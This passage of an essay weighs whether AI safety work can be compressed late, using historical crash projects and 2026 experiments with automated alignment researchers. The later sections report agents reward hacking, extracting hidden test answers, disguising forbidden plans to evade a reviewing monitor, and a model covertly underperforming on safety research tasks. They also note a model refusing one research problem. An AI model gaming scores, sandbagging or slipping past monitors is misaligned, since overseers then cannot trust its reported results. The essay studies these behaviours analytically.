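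The pretraining deadline is also earlier than it looks. If a large run takes three months and testing the result takes another month, a twelve-month crunch period has room for three consecutive runs. If testing reveals a harmful tendency after the first run and shows after the second that the attempted fix has failed, the company has one run left. Small models are much quicker to train, so researchers could use them before the crunch period to compare many mixtures of training data and discard the clearly harmful ones. They would still need a large run to test whether the best mixture works at full scale.

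## Late rescues and late failures in other fields

Most of the projects behind these figures were routine. In the crunch period, an AI company might instead treat safety work as an emergency and give it most of its staff, computing power and money. Emergencies in other fields are a closer comparison, and some went very well. Microsoft made Windows more secure in a few months in 2002, programmers around the world repaired old date calculations before the year 2000, and drug companies produced COVID-19 vaccines in about 11 months. The US government's health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, failed when it opened in October 2013 but mostly worked two months later. Boeing's 737 MAX went much worse, with two crashes and a repair that took 20 months.

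### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told staff to put security ahead of new features after a series of damaging attacks on the company's software. Microsoft's next server operating system, Windows Server 2003, was already in testing. Nobody had yet searched all of its code, some of it many years old, for ways an attacker could get in.

Microsoft's small security team decided to halt work on the product and train nearly 10,000 developers, according to TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014). *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) says the effort lasted two months. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) reports that work on the server system and two other Windows updates stopped for 10 to 12 weeks. If all 10,000 developers spent two months on security,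 the push took about 1,700 person-years. Microsoft put its total investment at $200 million, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003).

Lipner and Howard (2005), who helped run the push, write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that developers listed what an attacker might want from each component and how he could reach it, then reviewed the code and tried to break it. Before release, a team independent of the developers judged whether the product was ready.

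The results look good. By Microsoft's count, Windows 2000 Server had 40 "critical" or "important" security bulletins (announcements of flaws and their repairs) in the first 320 days after release, and Windows Server 2003 had 9. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 and 24, and an interview Microsoft published mentions 63% fewer serious vulnerabilities in the first year. The figures differ, but all are drops of more than 60%.

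Microsoft counted the bulletins itself, and their number also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws and how the company groups those flaws. Part of the improvement came from switching features off, which does improve security but is easier than making the features safe. In the two years after release, the system's web server needed one bulletin, for a component that Windows did not install by default. The push also did little for customers who kept their old software. Microsoft issued 60 bulletins for all its products in 2001 and had issued 48 by mid-September 2002.

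Two months would probably not have been enough without earlier preparation. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes a group that was already training Microsoft's developers and improving their tools two years before the push. Two of the company's engineers had also written a handbook on secure programming. Microsoft could also move its deadline, and it released the system in April 2003, more than a year after the push began. Even so, Lipner and Howard say the disruption to schedules would have been much harder to handle without active support from top management.

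Lipner and Howard write that the push had squeezed work from several earlier stages into a short time, and Microsoft later required that work throughout development. It kept a smaller push near the end so that reviewers could examine the finished product, including any old code in it. But if the last round of attacks reveals many flaws, Lipner and Howard think developers should return to the earlier stages rather than fix only those flaws. An AI company that found a lot of deception in its final tests of a model would face the same choice, but would know much less about which earlier stage to return to.

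### The year 2000

Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. This left a problem that had to be fixed by 2000, when a computer might read "00" as 1900, but few of the programmers expected their programs to last that long. In Columbia Engineering's oral history of the problem, the software researcher Capers Jones recalls that IBM knew about it early, but that he paid it little attention until the 1990s.

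Large-scale repairs for the Year 2000 computer problem began around 1995. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a slow start in the federal government. In May 1997 only 21% of the most important systems at 24 major departments and agencies could handle dates after 1999. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9%. The United States spent about $100 billion in total, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

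Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, says that Y2K repairs to large business programs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and that people expected a shortage of programmers to push this above $4 by 1998. Instead, the cost fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at finding and fixing dates. This allowed companies and countries that had started late to catch up.

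This is the best real example of the astronomers' argument for waiting until tools improve. But the late starters used tools that early starters had paid to develop. If everyone had waited until 1998, the tools would not have been ready. Similarly, one AI company might be able to defer safety work that other people are doing, but the whole industry could not.

Programmers also had an unusually good test: they could set a clock forward and see what happened. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Engineers could fix such errors and run the test again. The deadline could not move, but everyone knew it years ahead, and Thomas says most companies aimed to finish by December 1998.

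Some took shortcuts, such as keeping two-digit years but treating 00 to 19 as the 2000s and 20 to 99 as the 1900s, which only postponed the problem. Others bought replacement systems but ran out of time and cut testing short, and some of those systems later failed. The Pentagon could not process certain satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty repair.

From January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Thomas says the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

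### Was the spending needed?

People still disagree about how much of this work was necessary. The economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was wasted. The body coordinating Italy's response did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious trouble. Many small businesses waited until something broke to fix it. Quiggin thinks that fixing systems after they failed would have been the right policy for all but a few critical ones, and that people could have known this in time. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, but reportedly no critical system failed that year.

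The Senate committee concluded that the spending was justified. It thought observers had underestimated how much late starters repaired in the last two months of 1999 using others' experience. Many also turned their clocks back as a temporary fix, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on hand. Quiggin replies that if copying others worked so well, Australia could have done it too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

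Both sides had a stake in the answer. Thomas ran a consultancy's year 2000 business, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. But the errors Thomas lists in critical systems are specific, and much of Quiggin's evidence concerns small firms and offices that could cope with a broken computer for a day. Most likely, the critical repairs were worth making and many of the others weren't. Some fears were exaggerated. Experts had projected that 2–3% of the chips built into equipment would fail, but testing in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

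Quiggin notes in *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, that almost no serious research ever evaluated the repairs. So even for a well-documented success with a simple fault and a fixed date, it is unclear how much of the work was necessary.

### Vaccines in eleven months

A new vaccine normally takes more than ten years to develop. *Target Product Profile Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccines in Phase III Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that the first two COVID-19 vaccines authorised in the US, from Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna, took 11 months. Both use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the virus's spike protein. The body's cells make the spike protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

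According to *An Overview of the Use of Nanoparticles in Vaccine Development*, Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020, and Moderna's vaccine took only a couple of days to design. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the remaining time.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the US programme that supported six vaccines, shows where companies saved time in testing and where they did not.

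| Step | Usual practice | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal safety studies | Before trials in people | Partly during those trials, or replaced by data on similar vaccines |
| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Overlapping |
| Review of data before the largest trial | About six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
| Large-scale production | Mostly after the trials | During the trials |
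| Small safety trial before a large one | Required | Kept |
| Follow-up after the last dose | At least six months for a full licence | A median of two months for emergency use |

The large trials had 30,000 to 44,000 participants each, which is not small by normal standards. Participants in the two mRNA trials had to wait three or four weeks between doses and were then followed for a median of two months. Extra staff could not have shortened those nearly three months, which were about a quarter of the whole schedule. The usual six months of follow-up would have delayed authorisation until the spring of 2021. Regulators accepted a shorter period partly because most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks.

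Government funding removed a different kind of delay. Companies normally finish one trial before paying for the next, because the vaccine may fail. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, much of it to production that would be worthless if the trials went badly. It also backed several technologies at once. By the end of January 2021, five of the six vaccines were in their final trials but only two had been authorised.

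Even $13 billion could not create enough manufacturing capacity quickly. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by then, against a goal of 300 million. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and others struggled to find experienced managers.

Most of the science also predates the 11 months. By 1989, researchers had shown that mRNA wrapped in fatty particles could make human cells produce a protein, as *Oral mRNA Vaccines Against Infectious Diseases* recounts. Researchers tested an mRNA influenza vaccine in mice in 1993, according to *Emerging Trends in Lipid-Based Vaccine Delivery*. Scientists later found a chemical change that stopped the immune system from attacking the mRNA, and developed better particles to carry it. By 2017, working on the virus that causes MERS, they had also learned how to hold a coronavirus spike in the shape that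 produces the strongest antibodies. Pfizer and BioNTech had begun working together on influenza vaccines in 2018, as *Breaking the mold with RNA* notes.

Counting from 1989, development took almost 32 years, and the emergency covered the last 11 months. Earlier work also made the safety tests faster. One company argued that it did not need new animal studies because it already had more than ten on vaccines made in the same way.

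Scientists could not have designed a COVID-19 vaccine before the virus appeared, so its late start was not negligence. They had done the general work early and left only the specific work for the emergency, much as Ord recommended for dangers that are still hard to see. An AI company could similarly develop and test its methods for supervising agents on today's models, and leave only the work that depends on the new model for the crunch period. This would work less well if the new model differed from earlier ones in ways that matter for safety, whereas the new coronavirus was closely related to viruses scientists had already studied.

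### HealthCare.gov

The US health reform of 2010 required the government to open an online insurance market by October 2013. In *HealthCare.gov*, a 2016 case study, the inspector general of the US health department found that officials had spent too long settling policy and left too little time to build the site. Nobody was clearly in charge, and managers pressed ahead despite repeated warnings. Six people enrolled on the first day, and contractors told Congress that they had tested the whole system only in the last two weeks before launch.

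Three weeks later the White House put Jeffrey Zients, a former business executive, in charge of the repair, and the health department made one contractor responsible for coordinating the others. Engineers from technology companies joined them. The team installed proper monitoring, met daily and fixed the faults in order of priority. On 1 December the government reported more than 400 fixes. Errors had fallen from about 6% of page requests to under 1%, and the average response time had fallen from eight seconds to less than one. By the following spring, more than five million people had chosen a plan through the site.

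According to Brooks's law, adding so many newcomers should have caused more delay. It probably didn't because most of the faults were separate enough to fix at the same time, and everyone could see within hours whether a fix had worked. New management may have mattered more than new staff. The team was also repairing a site that contractors had spent two years building, rather than inventing a new one.

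The rescue was less complete than it appears from the figures. Officials postponed online enrolment for small businesses by a year, and parts of the system that paid insurers remained unfinished. Congress's auditors reported in 2014 that the cost of the main development contract had risen from $56 million to more than $209 million. The deadline also had some slack, because insurance bought through the site did not start until January and the government gave people an extra week in December to sign up.

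### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when its rival Airbus was winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient aircraft. A new design would have taken much longer, so Boeing put bigger engines on the 737, which had first flown in 1967. The engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input.

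*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, concluded that Boeing's decisions had been shaped by cost and schedule pressure and by its aim of sparing pilots new simulator training. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

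In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, on a Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing started work on a software change. The US regulator warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, even though it estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Five months after the first crash, a second in Ethiopia killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

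Boeing expected to finish the new software within weeks. But in June 2019 government pilots found another fault during simulator tests, and Boeing had to change how the aircraft's two flight computers checked each other. Regulators also required changes to wiring, warnings and pilot training, and several wanted to review the design for themselves. The US grounding lasted from March 2019 to November 2020.

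The committee's case about pressure is persuasive but hard to prove. Every commercial aircraft has a budget and a schedule, so investigators will always find signs of pressure after a disaster. Boeing might have made the same mistake about the sensor even with another two years. The evidence about the repair is clearer. HealthCare.gov and the 737 MAX both had faulty software, and fixing the aircraft took ten times as long. Boeing had enough programmers, but most of the time went on finding out what else was wrong and satisfying regulators that the aircraft was safe.

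### Where late work succeeded

| Case | Work left until late | Intense period | Resources | What existed beforehand | How people checked the result | Could the deadline move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | A full security review | 2–3 months | Up to 10,000 developers | A security team, a handbook and tools | Attacks, independent review, later flaw counts | Yes |
| Year 2000 | Unambiguous dates | About 5 years | $100 billion in the US | Working programs | Clocks set forward | No |
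| Vaccines | A design for this virus | 11 months | $13 billion from the US government | About 30 years of research | Randomised trials | There was a target date but no fixed limit |
| HealthCare.gov | Testing the whole site | About 2 months | Several contractors and outside engineers | A nearly complete site | Live error rates and speeds | The launch did not, but later dates did |
| 737 MAX | Protection against a failed sensor | 20 months for the repair | Boeing and several regulators | An aircraft design from the 1960s | Simulator and flight tests | Yes, once regulators had grounded it |

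In the four rescues, people knew what they were trying to produce. A program had to read 2000 correctly, a website had to enrol people, and a vaccine had to prevent a disease. Security is a vaguer goal, but Microsoft's developers at least had long lists of known mistakes to look for. Some AI safety work has a similarly clear goal, such as making a filter block a known kind of attack, but conceptual alignment research does not.

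A good test mattered at least as much. The website team got results within hours and the vaccine companies waited months, but both could tell whether their work had succeeded. Microsoft's test was weaker, since attackers kept finding flaws that its reviewers had missed. Boeing had simulators, test pilots and a regulator, but still put an unsafe aircraft into service because nobody had properly tested the assumption about how pilots would react. The British hospitals had a program that appeared to work. At Boeing and the hospitals, more labour would have helped only if someone had used it to question the right assumption.

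Earlier work helped every rescue, but it is not always an advantage. The mRNA scientists had tools they could apply to a new virus, whereas Boeing had a product it was reluctant to change. Because of its long experience with the 737, Boeing kept an old design that did not suit the new engines, and hundreds of the aircraft were flying before anyone understood the danger. Byrnes similarly fears discovering late that a whole approach to AI is wrong.

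The successful teams also had permission to stop other work or spend heavily. Microsoft stopped developing its next server system, and governments paid for vaccine doses that might have gone to waste. An AI company in the crunch period would have to do something similar while its competitors kept developing AI. In 2002 Microsoft could delay its product without losing many customers, because most of them had no easy alternative to Windows.

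### What five known outcomes can prove

These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often late efforts succeed. Estimating that would require a list of all the emergency projects that began with similar problems and resources, and nobody has one. Looking only at successes may also exaggerate the importance of their shared features, such as clear targets and good tests, since many failed projects had them too.

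A vaccine has proved much harder to develop for HIV than for COVID-19. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later there was still no licensed vaccine, despite billions of dollars, a clear target and the same kinds of trial. HIV mutates quickly and hides inside immune cells, and people almost never clear it without treatment. Most people recover from COVID-19, which was good evidence from the beginning that a vaccine could train the immune system to defeat it. Planners in 1984 did not know which kind of problem they faced, so they could not have said whether more money would produce a vaccine in two years or in fifty. Nobody has evidence comparable to the COVID-19 recoveries that alignment is the easier kind of problem.

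In most of the cases, problems could also be fixed after release. Microsoft kept sending out patches, and engineers corrected most of the remaining date errors within hours or days. The vaccine trials excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines and were too small to detect very rare side effects. Early monitoring of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine found 11.1 cases of severe allergic reaction per million doses. At that rate, a trial that gave two doses to about 20,000 people would probably have had none. Doctors could watch for the reaction and treat it, and the health authorities changed their advice.

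The rescue of HealthCare.gov depended entirely on a second chance, because its engineers learned what was wrong from the failures of the live site. Boeing also had a second chance after the first 737 MAX crash, when the regulator could have grounded the aircraft. AI developers may not get one with a highly capable model, and they have no equivalent of a flight simulator in which to provoke its most dangerous behaviour safely beforehand.

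## Experiments with AI systems that do safety research

Human teams carried out all of these projects. In 2026, researchers began publishing experiments on automated alignment research, in which AI agents plan or carry out the work. These experiments are more direct evidence about compression than anything from software or medicine, because they record how long agents took on real safety problems and sometimes how well people did on the same problems.

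### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI that is much more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem on a small scale by having a weak model teach a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teacher labelled which of two chatbot answers was better, and the student had to learn to make that judgement from those labels, some of which were wrong.

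A good training method leaves the student much better than its teacher. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% using the teacher's labels has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

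Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They proposed methods, trained models, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

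The agents got a far better result in slightly less time, but it's hard to estimate a speed-up from this because nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents may not have been cheaper either. At $150 an hour, 14 eight-hour days of a researcher's time would cost $16,800, not counting computing.

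Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Without a suggested direction, the nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. According to Anthropic, they still reached almost three times the human score, but that is well short of 0.97. The researchers kept the agents from converging by giving each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Thinking of thousands of different starting points would be much harder than thinking of nine. The work was also partly serial, since each training run took up to two hours and the agents used the results to decide what to try next.

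### Moving the methods elsewhere

The agents' methods did not always work on new kinds of problems. The researchers applied the two best methods to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

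Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, but here it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that their setup was too simple, and they tested only one method, so a better attempt might have worked. But a company in the crunch period would need methods that work on its largest model, and this experiment produced no evidence of any.

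The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. In coding, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs instead. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they caught and patched the loopholes, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

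### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, published in August 2026, was closer to what companies do before they release a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The ten were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

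For each failure, four copies of Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed the published research. Five more copies then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shared the result with all five agents. The agents could not train the model to imitate a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

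The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method also failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

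The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. In two sycophancy runs with the full set-up, for example, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The top method for each failure also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, an auditing tool that plays out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In a longer experiment, 12 agents spent a week on each of two bigger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures at the same time.

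These tests make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular benchmarks. However, their success depended on benchmarks that people had already built and validated. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A company that found a new failure during the crunch period would need several reliable tests for it before its agents could work this way.

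### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea, which Chen's team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

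The comparison is unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the checks for damage. An experienced researcher might have fixed one of those ideas after seeing its results once. A fairer experiment would give people the same 48 hours, chips and feedback.

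Still, a company can clearly do more at once with the agents. It could start on all ten failures the same afternoon with 50 agents, whereas few companies could spare 50 alignment researchers. If each group of five worked for the full 48 hours, the fees for all 50 agents would total less than $10,000.

Human suggestions about where to begin did not seem to help. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either, although different starting points had helped the earlier agents. The later agents were more capable and had a shared survey of the literature, which may explain the difference. Work with a good scoring metric seems to fit the additive model better than the multiplicative one, because human direction did not make the agents' labour more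 productive.

But the agents relied heavily on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, building on work published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used an established way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. This approach is sensible if a known method needs only some adjustment, but the results give little evidence about whether agents could fix failures for which nobody has published a promising method.

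### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of the companies' plan, in which each model helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

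If a weaker model can do most of a company's alignment training in two and a half days, that is strong evidence that safety work can be compressed. But the score came from the same kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 had used to choose between its attempts, so it probably favours Sonnet 5's version. The audit also covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training must address many other kinds of behaviour. The two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general capability index, so the experiment can't show how well the approach would work across a larger gap in ability.

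The monitor caught less cheating by agents in the main experiments than by the earlier agents, though it may have missed some. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents had written training data that copied a benchmark's format, or had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

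Better design probably explains part of the improvement. These agents submitted whole trained models and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't extract the answers one at a time. Another copy of Opus 4.8 also read their code before it ran. However, 2.4% is only the rate of cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

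### When each experiment takes longer

The agents could try so many ideas because each took only half an hour to train and the tests were quick. Five agents tried about 150 methods in two days, or about 30 each. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each method took three days to test, testing 30 one after another would take three months, however quickly the agents thought of them.

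More agents might not shorten this much. In the sycophancy runs, agents that could not read each other's findings closed 17% of the gap, compared with 23% for agents that could. Each setup was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that some of the progress was serial. Chen and colleagues expect that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They propose training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers run fewer long ones.

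### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Safety also depends on ordinary software, such as the programs that store a model and control who can use it. Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing can find flaws but can't show that none are left. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, and a small program called a proof checker can verify every step of the proof.

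Such proofs used to take too much labour for most software. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs can do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). During the work, Claude also found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

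The new proofs cover much less than seL4's, so applying seL4's rate of 20 person-years each to 123 libraries, which gives nearly 2,500 person-years, greatly overstates the labour saved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 existing fuzz tests, each of which calls a particular part of a library. Claude proved that the program would exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, but the library could still give wrong answers. The proofs also assume a simplified model of the processor and operating system.

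The seL4 proofs cover much more, showing that the kernel meets its specification and that one program cannot alter another's data without permission. In August, Proofcraft (2026), which maintains the proofs, also proved that the kernel stops programs on one common type of processor from learning information they are not authorised to have. This completed a set of proofs for that processor, the first of which appeared in 2024.

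AI can prove properties of this stronger kind too. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how agents at Google DeepMind had proved that the encryption library of the messaging app Signal provides its main security guarantees. One of these is that someone who steals a user's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define what "secure" means and how the processor behaves. People guided the agent that wrote the definitions of security.

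Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects every invalid attempt. An agent can fail repeatedly without harm, and nobody has to read millions of lines of proof. But the checker can't verify that the specification matches what people wanted. Anthropic and Theorem had existing tests to start from, and Signal's designers had described what their system should guarantee. Nobody has a comparable specification for an honest model, so these methods can protect the computers around a model but can't yet prove that the model is aligned.

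Even in software security, other people can slow the work down, because finding a flaw protects nobody until a maintainer repairs it and users install the new version. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that Claude has found in open-source software and that people have reviewed and reported. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of repairs for 629, about 12%. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company.

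### Choosing which experiments to run

Research also requires judgement about what to try. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this judgement with eight problems in AI research. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the model was compared with the best human attempt.

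The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, could match the best expert's score with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval for the 2.3 estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The reduction in computing still matters for compression because the experiments ran one after another, so halving the computing needed to reach a result also halves the wait for it.

Redwood Research's rough formula implies that a whole research programme would go about 1.45 times as fast if better choices made each hour of computing worth 2.3 hours, even if nobody worked faster. The gain may soon be much larger. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the advantage in computing had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

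However, the quality of the models' final results had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models were improving quickly at reaching results that experts could also reach, but more slowly at going beyond them. The faster trend applies to routine experiments, while the slower one may be a better guide to alignment problems that nobody has solved.

TasteVal is also mostly about general AI research, although one of its subjects is making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick, reliable feedback, and they supplied the problems instead of asking the models to find good ones. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems. Refusals could be a bigger obstacle in safety research, which often involves writing attacks or provoking harmful behaviour.

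AI did less well in a test of judgement about safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. With so few pairs, this is only weak evidence that the model did better than guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

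The two tests differ in too many ways to show exactly what is difficult for AI. TasteVal used actual results as its standard, while TASTE used human opinion, so a model could lose points in TASTE for recognising a good idea that most researchers had overlooked. The researchers also disagreed on nearly a quarter of the pairs, even though Baig and colleagues had let them discuss their differences and kept only judgements they felt strongly about. This makes it hard to train a model to choose better proposals, because nobody can be sure which choices are correct.

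Wen and colleagues think having many different ideas might make up for poor judgement. It did in their experiment, where the agents could test ideas cheaply and get a score within hours. It would help much less in choosing a long-term research direction, because a company could not afford to try hundreds of directions.

### Most safety tasks have no benchmark

There is no broad benchmark for AI safety research. Existing benchmarks cover only narrow parts of the field, such as finding hidden behaviour in a model. AI companies and some of their suppliers have other, internal tests. In November 2026, the online essay *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposed building a broad benchmark called AISafetyResearchBench.

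frmsaul would include tasks with a number that anyone can check, such as making a model resist jailbreaks or finding out what is wrong with a deliberately flawed one. Some important questions are much harder to score. One is whether a safety technique will keep working on a smarter model, since the model needed for the test does not exist yet.

Regularly running a broad benchmark of safety tasks might also reveal whether agents hold back on safety work in particular, although they could hold back on the benchmark too. frmsaul points to OpenAI's disclosure that its model GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. If agents do this mainly on safety work, a company can't use their results in other research to estimate how much safety work they will do.

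### Which kinds of safety work agents have compressed

Anthropic's test of its classifiers may still be the clearest case of compression, because people and AI answered the same questions. The other experiments compare different amounts of work, or compare people who had only one attempt with agents that could try again.

| Kind of safety work | Best evidence so far | Has AI compressed it? |
|---|---|---|
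| Testing filters against attacks | One or two days instead of weeks or months | Yes |
| Proving that software will not crash | 123 libraries | Yes, within narrow limits |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | 5,087 reported, 629 known repairs | Finding them, yes, but not getting them all repaired |
| Improving a training method with a clear score | 0.97 of the gap recovered, against 0.23 for people | Probably, but the gains may not reach production models |
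| Reducing known alignment failures | Better than one-shot human ideas after 6.4 hours | Probably, when good benchmarks exist |
| Aligning a slightly stronger model | 65% after 60 hours, against 72% for the released model | Perhaps, for ten known failures |
| Choosing between safety research proposals | 60% agreement with researchers, who agree with each other 77% of the time | No |
| Finding kinds of failure that nobody has a test for | None of these experiments covered it | Unknown |
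| Conceptual research | None of these experiments covered it | Unknown |

Most of the successes are in the empirical and direct work that Cotton-Barratt expected AI to learn first. They also involved small models, short experiments or problems that people had already defined well. Chen and colleagues write that their results may not extend to hard-to-check tasks, where there are no clear success criteria and people make systematic errors of judgement.

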